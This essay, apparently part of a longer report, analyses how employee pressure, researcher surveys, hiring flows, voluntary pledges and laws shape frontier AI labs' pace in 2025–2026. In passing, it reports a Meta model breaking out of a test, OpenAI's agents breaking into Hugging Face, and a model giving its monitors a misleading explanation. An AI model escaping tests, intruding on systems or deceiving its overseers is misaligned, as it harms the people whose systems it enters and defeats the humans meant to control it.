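At first sight, staff have more influence over politics, secrecy and military work than over the pace of development. They got Google to leave Project Maven, won former OpenAI employees the freedom to speak and probably helped to stop a donation. On pace, they were plainly refused once, and the accidents could explain the several slowdowns that did happen.

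Whether a lab agrees to a request may depend less on the subject than on how much the lab would give up. Maven brought Google a tiny share of its revenue, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing in the other two concessions. None of the three concessions gave a rival a lead in AI research. A long delay in training would, so a lab has the same reason to refuse one whoever asks. Staff have also lost on subjects where labs supposedly concede more easily. Google dismissed the people who protested against the Israeli contract, and OpenAI has twice dismissed researchers over secrecy.

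The military record is mixed for AI labs as well. In February 2026, while the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Manton Reece (2026) quotes their warning that the department was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, although it said the agreement kept similar limits. Curi reports that researchers later complicated Anthropic's attempts at a deal with the Pentagon. The researchers were pushing in the same direction as the company's stated principles, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

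Anthropic's November decision to wait 14 days before new models help to build their successors is the best candidate for a case where staff pressure slowed development. It addresses automated research, the subject of the July letter, and goes beyond what repairing a test environment would require. But Amodei had given his own reasons for such limits in September. Some senior researchers at Meta also signed the letter, and one of Meta's models also broke out of a test, yet Mark Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown. This suggests that staff pressure alone is not enough, though the comparison is rough and would be stronger if anyone had published the number of signatories at each company.

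### Shares and the temptation to speed up

The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 is the main evidence that employees will oppose restraint when their shares are at stake, but it doesn't prove that they will. The employees who signed the letter asked for Altman's return and a new board, not faster training, and the board had not said that it dismissed him to slow OpenAI down.

Their wealth was also under far greater threat than it would normally be from a pause. In a hypothetical case, an employee with shares worth $10 million would lose $300,000 if a delay lowered the price by 3 per cent, but she could lose nearly all their value if most of her colleagues left for another company. She might accept the first loss calmly even if she would do almost anything to prevent the second.

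In 2026 some employees called for a pause even though it could have cost them money. Coxon's supporters at Anthropic spoke out about two months before the company sold shares to the public. Marks wrote that the more senior people at AI companies are, the more the risks worry them. Senior people usually own more stock, so if he is right, wealth does not simply make employees favour speed. Kokotajlo had gone further in 2024 by risking his shares to speak freely. However, these examples include only people who chose to speak. Colleagues who wanted to protect the share price had no need to write a letter, because the companies were still building new models.

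By Zarkesh's argument, money may not be the strongest motive, because researchers who trust only their own lab can push for speed without feeling guilty.

### Do labs fear losing their researchers?

Wiblin argues that pressure from inside and outside AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the talent they need. Brockman's message to his staff supports the second reason, as does how quickly Altman and Amodei responded to the alarm after Coxon left.

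People close to the companies instead told Curi that executives were already adapting because the political backlash had grown and accidents had drawn more scrutiny. OpenAI's treatment of its own staff before and after the break-in supports this explanation. Its researchers were already hard to replace in the spring of 2026, yet executives told two of them that tests could not wait. By late September the company had stopped most work on its best models. The researchers were not much harder to replace by then, but the accidents had shown that they were right. The comparison is imperfect because far more people were complaining by September, and more of them may have been willing to leave.

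The October dismissals also count against a simple version of Wiblin's claim. If OpenAI had feared losing its safety researchers above all else, it would not have dismissed three well-known ones, especially while their colleagues were already uneasy. It evidently considered something else more important, perhaps protecting its secrets.

### Why so few threaten to stop work

The only protest in the table where most of a lab's staff threatened to leave succeeded within days. No group has publicly made such a threat over safety. Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers should organise, because a lab could not easily replace even a dozen of the best. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. It would cover demands about whistleblowing or the staffing of safety teams, and perhaps about automated research, because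 that could take the researchers' own jobs. A company could lawfully dismiss employees who went on strike only over the danger to humanity. The law also excludes supervisors, so some of the senior researchers with the most leverage would have no protection.

Organised staff might help labs that are reluctant to slow down alone because they fear a rival would go ahead. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to refuse to build a model whose reasoning nobody could read, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one. Company executives worry that competition law forbids them to make such a deal. Astral Codex Ten expects workers to face less scrutiny, though it concedes that such an agreement might be at the edge of what is legal. Researchers at Meta or in China could still build the model.

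The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has begun to help employees hold their companies to safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, asked people who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. Most would have to trust one another a good deal to do so, because an employee who strikes with only ten others risks her job and probably achieves nothing. She would risk much less if several hundred joined.

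### Requests that never became public

Nearly all these cases are known because someone spoke publicly, so they are an unreliable basis for calculating how often staff succeed. Suppose employees make 20 public requests in a year and win 10 of them, and make another 80 in private and win eight. Outsiders would see a success rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate would be 18 per cent. If managers instead granted 60 of the private requests, the true rate would be 70 per cent, and outsiders would underestimate staff influence.

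The ignored emails at OpenAI were private until reporters obtained them. They came to light because of a later disaster, so they are no more typical than the public protests. When an executive drops a risky plan after talking privately with a trusted researcher, reporters have nothing to find. The most valuable employees may rarely need to sign a letter because they can influence decisions this way.

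## What researchers say in surveys and where they choose to work

Letters, leaks and resignations come from people who acted on their worries. Surveys can also reach researchers who never sign a letter or talk to a reporter, and job moves show what people do when acting on an opinion costs them money.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, collected in December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

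In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Felton 2024, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*). A respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely could still give a high figure if she fears that people will permanently lose control of their future.

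*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, and The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* gives its answers on pace. The two rounds compare as follows:

| | 2023 round | Round published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
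| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | By 2047 | By 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | By 2116 | By 2098 |
| Prefer faster progress | About 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer slower progress | About 35% | 34% |

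Felton mistakenly calls the 2023 median a mean. The mean was more than three times as high, because a minority gave very large answers. The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

AI Impacts asked which global rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. The answers hardly changed, although the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent. This question is milder than asking whether a lab should stop a training run, and much milder than asking whether respondents would refuse to work on one.

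An evenly divided profession puts little pressure on any particular lab. If everyone AI Impacts invited to its survey had answered as the respondents did, about 6,800 people would want slower progress and as many would want faster progress. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom are not researchers, so a lab of its size could in principle fill its research posts from either group. The opinions that matter to a lab are those of the few people it cannot replace, and an average across the profession does not show what those people think.

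Critics often object to the low response rate. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had never opened the 2023 survey. Korzekwa and co-authors at AI Impacts checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But such a check can compare only what is known about everyone invited, such as where they work, so it can't show whether people who didn't respond held different opinions.

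In the latest round, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. If non-respondents were half as likely to think so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, still a substantial minority.

Wording seems to matter less for the risk question than for others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the risk question produced similar answers in 2023. Asking about the automation of occupations instead of tasks moved the expected date by 56 years in the latest round, and the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why.

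AI Impacts probably surveyed too few lab employees, which is a more serious problem for judging influence on the labs. It found respondents through their publications, and frontier labs now publish less. The survey also came before the Hugging Face break-in and most of the progress in automated research.

Newer surveys are smaller. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than 9 percentage points, so the result cannot show that opinion has changed since AI Impacts found 34 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered over several rounds and could revise their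 views. They named competition as one of the five sources of the most severe harm, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

### Do the risk estimates rest on knowledge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such probabilities deserve very little weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, like the one insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, like the one astronomers have for the paths of asteroids. Nobody has either for extinction caused by AI, so even researchers who know how to build AI models have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how well they have judged such events before.

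The spread of answers supports this objection. The middle 90 per cent of 1,321 researchers' estimates ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). If the researchers shared decisive knowledge, they would presumably disagree less. But agreement would not prove that they had such knowledge. The paper also put the question to language models, whose answers clustered around 10 per cent, but the models probably learned from many of the same texts.

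An estimate of extinction risk can affect a lab even if it is wrong, because a researcher who believes it may resign, and her employer can still need her work even if it dismisses the number as guesswork. That the estimates are guesswork is a stronger objection to the idea that staff change their leaders' minds, because a chief executive has little reason to defer to an engineer's guess about extinction. By contrast, the OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the break-in knew how the company was running its tests.

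### What lab researchers say about automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

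That 80 per cent describes the people interviewed, not the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk probably found the subject more important than those who didn't. The team found seven of the interviewees by searching for papers on topics like recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Field alone devised the themes, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the paper's charts, so nobody measured how often a second human reader would have classified them differently.

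In the interviews, lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some lab staff attributed the difference to having watched progress from the inside, where earlier objections had turned out to be false. Sceptics responded that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Participants also said that people who believe in automated research tend to leave universities for the labs, which could explain the difference even if working at a lab changed no one's mind.

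Ten interviewees expected financial pressure to make labs release models that could do AI research. One start-up founder said labs had to raise another $20 billion every year, which meant managing investors' expectations and showing growing revenue. But twelve mentioned the advantage of keeping such a model away from competitors, and ten said serving customers would take computing power away from research. Of the 20 who made a clear prediction, half expected labs to keep these models internal and a fifth expected a public release. On this account, investors influence which models a lab sells, but have much less effect on how it uses AI in its own research.

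Surveying lab employees is difficult. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, runs an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers raising concerns and what discourages people from doing so, not how fast their company should go. Anonymity makes it hard to tell who is answering, so AIWI includes questions about details only insiders should know. Employers may also object. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its staff about internal whistleblowing channels.

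### Why signatures and interviews are not samples

A random sample gives everyone in a group a known chance of being selected. If the frontier labs employ about 15,000 people, surveying 400 of them at random would estimate any percentage to within about 5 points, provided all 400 answered. More people, 1,386, eventually signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but they selected themselves, so no margin of error applies.

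*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Press accounts described the letter as a call for a slowdown, but someone who wanted no slowdown today could sign it so that the means to slow down would be available later. Managers signed it too, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the letter is not simply a case of employees pressing their managers.

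Press interviews have a similar weakness. Axios based its November 2026 report on unreleased models on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah, some insiders thought the problems could be fixed and others wanted to halt training, but there is no count of either group. Even if only 2 per cent of 15,000 lab employees were alarmed, that would be 300 people, more than ten times the number of sources Axios used. IBTimes UK notes that the report did not name the employees who feared their leaders would put profit first, so readers can't tell how senior they were or which teams they worked on.

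The report still has value, since a few well-placed witnesses can establish that a model gave its human monitors a misleading explanation if they saw it happen. But so few people cannot show how many of their colleagues want to stop.

The non-profit Palisade Research acknowledges the same limitation in its filmed interviews with current and former lab employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found participants through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are over-represented, and that it had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The only person from Anthropic in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who now runs Palisade.

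The interviews help explain why researchers who fear AI keep working at the labs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the danger. His answer is consistent, but it means that a high estimate of risk is a poor predictor of resignation, since worried researchers may stay because they are worried. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

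### What Meta's offers revealed

In mid-2025, Meta set out to build a new research team by hiring from its rivals. That June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, because only a few senior people could get such sums and the money was not simply a signing bonus. Within weeks, Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new lab and a year later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

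Some researchers who first turned Meta down later agreed to join. According to the *New York Times*, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, refused about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. *Wired* reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executives, with offers mostly between $200 million and $500 million. Nobody had accepted by then, and Meta disputed the details. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up who had reportedly refused a package worth up to $1.5 billion, joined Meta that October.

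Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that many Anthropic employees had rejected Meta's offers, and that some would not speak to Mark Zuckerberg. He refused to match individual offers, arguing that it would be unfair to colleagues who were just as skilled. This is some evidence that people valued Anthropic for reasons other than pay, though Amodei is not a neutral source and gave no numbers.

Employees who refuse a huge offer do not necessarily give up much money, and staying could be a sound investment as well as an act of loyalty. Investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, so an employee with 1 per cent of its shares already had $120 million on paper and could hope for more. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September. An employee with $10 million of its shares in March would have had nearly $30 million by September, before allowing for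 new shares issued to investors.

Meta's offers don't show that the researchers wanted caution, or that Meta promised it to recruit them. The terms Curi describes may matter more for influence. Besides high pay, leading researchers get favourable vesting schedules, which set when employees come to own their promised shares, so they may have less to lose by resigning.

### Does a reputation for safety keep staff?

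The venture capital firm SignalFire compared job moves in its *State of Talent Report* (2025). Of the employees each company had hired at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year was:

| Company | Retention |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

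SignalFire builds job histories from online professional profiles and other public records. This lets it follow far more people than a survey could, but profiles may be vague or out of date. They seldom show whether a person quit or lost their job, why they moved, or which offers they rejected. Someone who worked on safety may be listed only as a research engineer. The figures also predate Meta's hiring campaign and the accidents and protests of 2026.

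The labs' retention rates do not closely match their reputations for safety. Google DeepMind's rate was only two percentage points below Anthropic's, which would be four people in a group of 200 recruits. Non-compete terms may have helped Google DeepMind, which has used them to keep some British staff from joining a rival for up to a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce such terms.

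Growth alone could produce a lopsided flow of engineers. Suppose that 100 engineers leave OpenAI in a year and 20 leave Anthropic, and that each takes the first suitable vacancy without considering which company is safer. If Anthropic has 32 per cent of the vacancies open to those leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI has 20 per cent of the vacancies open to those leaving Anthropic, 32 engineers will move from OpenAI to Anthropic and four will move the other way, a ratio of eight to one.

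Past gains in share value do not obviously explain why fewer people would leave Anthropic. OpenAI's valuation rose about 3.5-fold between early 2024 and spring 2025, from $86 billion to $300 billion, while Anthropic's rose about 3.3-fold, from $18.4 billion to $61.5 billion. But staff also care about future gains, and Anthropic was smaller, with more room to grow. SignalFire credited the freedom Anthropic gives researchers and Claude's popularity with developers. OpenAI had also dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, which could have driven people out whether or not they worried about safety.

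Offers that two labs made to the same person would be better evidence, and Stern used this comparison for biologists. If a reputation for safety attracts staff, some should accept less money from the more careful lab, and safety specialists should do so more often than sales staff. Recruitment should also suffer when a lab weakens a safety promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause, so its records of accepted and rejected offers before and after that date could test this. If growth and share value are the main attractions, the change should have made little difference to recruitment.

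### Where safety researchers go

The careers of well-known safety researchers offer some evidence that Anthropic attracts them. Jan Leike joined it in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. Schulman left about six months later for Thinking Machines, which was not known mainly for safety. But OpenAI has also recruited from Anthropic, hiring Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to lead its work on preparing for severe risks.

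Others left the frontier labs altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. AIWI followed six whistleblowers who had raised concerns under their own names. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one criticised their employer and still works there, and one won a legal case but cannot find work. Whistleblowers are not typical of safety staff, and a list of famous departures leaves out people who quietly changed teams or returned to a university.

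OpenAI had a commercial reason to regret losing Leike when he joined Anthropic, a competitor. A researcher who leaves to start a non-profit does not strengthen a rival, though she can criticise her old lab freely.

### How much research can AI take over?

Researchers can pressure a lab only while it needs them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several signs that this need is changing. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, though this is probably too high, according to the paper. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

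In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may have given Claude too much credit. If they wrongly counted 10 per cent of the work people led as Claude's, the true figure for August would be about 18 per cent. A constant error of that size cannot explain the whole rise, because it would have pushed the February figure far above 1 per cent. An error that large in August would have to have grown since February along with Claude's role, perhaps because more tasks became hard to classify.

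The 26 per cent also implies a much smaller gain than a fourfold rise in productivity. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without using any of the researchers' time, and they did the rest at their old speed, the lab would work about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so both figures can be right, but neither shows how many researchers a lab could do without.

Researchers' leverage depends as much on which kinds of work AI can do as on how much. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. That would leave the researchers with the best judgement in a strong position. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the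 time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. If that result carries over to the decisions that matter most, even good judgement may not protect a researcher's leverage for long. One professor told Field and colleagues that researchers would "become irrelevant" as companies needed fewer of them.

A group can lose its leverage well before AI replaces everyone in it. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 researchers, 40 can stop a project that needs 70 people by refusing to work on it. If Claude takes over 26 per cent of the work and needs almost no supervision, the project needs only 52 people and can go ahead without them. Stopping it would then take 49 refusals. If supervising Claude takes more skill than most researchers have, a much smaller group could stop the project, but it would have to include the people who know how to check Claude's work.

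## How laws and expected laws affect what labs promise and do

A legislature can stop a project even if researchers are willing to work on it and investors are willing to fund it. But few laws now in force give anyone the power to stop AI training, so much of the legal influence on labs so far has come from laws they expected, feared or helped to write.

### Three ways an expected law can act

A lab may act early to shape a law or make it seem unnecessary. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a shutdown method in place before training. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic won amendments that weakened its enforcement, and the governor vetoed it. The state's next attempt, SB 53, mostly required disclosure. Anthropic endorsed that bill in September 2025, although the company would have preferred a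 federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Lobbying like this changes the law more than the lab's own practices, and it costs far less than the cuts in toxic releases that chemical firms made under the threat of regulation.

A lab may instead wait, because taking precautions that the law does not yet require of its rivals could put it behind. The law may also weaken before it takes effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements. Suppose that preparing for a law costs $50 million now or $60 million at the last minute, and the law has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing first. Waiting then costs $42 million on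 average, so a company that cares only about money will wait. The federal government has raised that chance for state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge them.

Investors, finally, may put a price on the risk that a government stops the lab. If q is the yearly chance of a stop, d its length in days and r the revenue lost per day, the expected loss is

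q × d × r

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lab has a 10 per cent chance each year of a 30-day stop that costs $150 million a day. The expected loss is $450 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $225 million a year to shareholders, even if they care only about their own returns.

The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports one such stop, in which American export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic restored it on 1 July. But the risk of a stop gives a lab a reason to add a safeguard only if the safeguard makes a stop less likely. If officials act because of a political quarrel, a lab gains more by repairing the relationship or by seeking a law that limits what officials can do. The stop did not frighten off investors, who bought Anthropic's shares above the advertised price range five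 months later.

### How well labs keep promises that no law enforces

Starting in July 2023, 16 companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) breaks the eight commitments into specific checks and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

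The scores count only what a company disclosed, and security teams have good reasons to keep quiet, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Still, the zeros mean that outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept that promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI labs. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts graded the labs on that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control.

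The panel's grades depend more on judgement than Wang and co-authors' checks do, and the institute has a position to defend. Both studies also give labs credit for publishing, so a law that forced labs to publish more would raise their scores even if they trained their models as before. Neither study can show that a promise caused good conduct, since a careful company might have done the same without one.

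### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models above a certain capability. The system, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaces its ability to follow the safety procedures. The October 2024 version described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Both versions included a narrow exception. In the first, Anthropic foresaw loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In a footnote to the second, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold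 without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the whole promise to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
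| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, and Anthropic promises no delay in that situation. Yet the race models predict the most danger in that situation, and it is probably the usual one, since Amodei says the leading American labs are close together.

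The threshold is also hard to apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed within a year, but it used a different starting point and looked at a narrower kind of progress, so the estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

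In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave ambiguous thresholds as one reason for it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a slower laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

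The argument about rivals is the most important one for judging whether the law matters. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. On this account, the company gave up a promise partly because no law was passed that would have bound its rivals.

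Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One writes in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and had invited the critic to hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not one that would interfere much with its business.

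By CSET's definition, a pledge is a credible signal only if its maker suffers for backing down. Anthropic received a lot of criticism for changing its pledge, but nine months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record. Nobody has published figures on whether the change hurt its recruiting. The original pledge therefore seems to have been a weaker signal than it looked, and future pledges will probably be weaker still.

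Anthropic's new policy removes some rules but adds others. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. It also sets public safety goals, though the company says these are not hard commitments. In November, Anthropic postponed a training run even though no published promise clearly required it to. A lab can evidently pause without a pledge, but it then decides how long the pause lasts, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether that is long enough.

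### What the binding laws reach

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois has passed SB 315, which Curi describes as a transparency bill, but it is too recent to compare labs' conduct before and after.

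| Rule | Training | Use inside the lab | Release and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass a computing threshold | Unclear for a model that never reaches the market | Documentation, and for the largest models also evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | No power to stop a run | Safety plans must cover it, and the largest developers send the state regular summaries of the risks | Published safety plans, a report with each new model, and incident reports |
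| New York's RAISE Act | No power to stop a run | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with a shorter deadline for incident reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No limit | Internal controls, with an outside auditor | Voluntary |

The start date of the EU's duties provides a small natural test of whether they affected when labs released models. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a lab that found the duties burdensome had a reason to release early. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to get the extra two years. Either OpenAI didn't consider the duties very burdensome or its commercial timetable mattered more.

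Elon Musk's xAI is more likely to have changed its behaviour because of the law. It had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but missed its own deadline of May 2025. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice that summer and published the framework in August, within weeks of when the Act's duties began. Public criticism could also explain the timing, and publishing a framework is much easier than delaying a model. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still binds the company.

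California's law penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. That makes plans more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or more vaguely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was mainly about an ambiguous sentence in the framework. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. thezvi concludes that the company will, if necessary, write one version for the law and another "for real".

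The fines are small relative to the labs' revenue. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's revenue rate in that quarter.

SB 53 was already in force, but it did not stop OpenAI's executives from telling two employees that tests could not wait for better monitoring, or OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi points out that the break-in fell far short of the usual legal threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, though any reasonable person would want a lab to report it. The EU and California laws have changed what labs publish, but no lab is known to have delayed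 a training run because of either.

General state law may reach further than state AI laws. According to thezvi, eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked for an order barring it from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that they share human values. It is uncertain whether a court will agree, but the request directly concerns training, which none of the state AI laws does.

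Securities law has also made it easier to believe Anthropic's claim that it postponed the training run. Outsiders never saw the original date, so they could not check that it had moved. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, though scornful of the delay, notes that the prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anyone who read the risk factors before buying shares therefore knew about a delay, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic hid the delay until it had investors' money.

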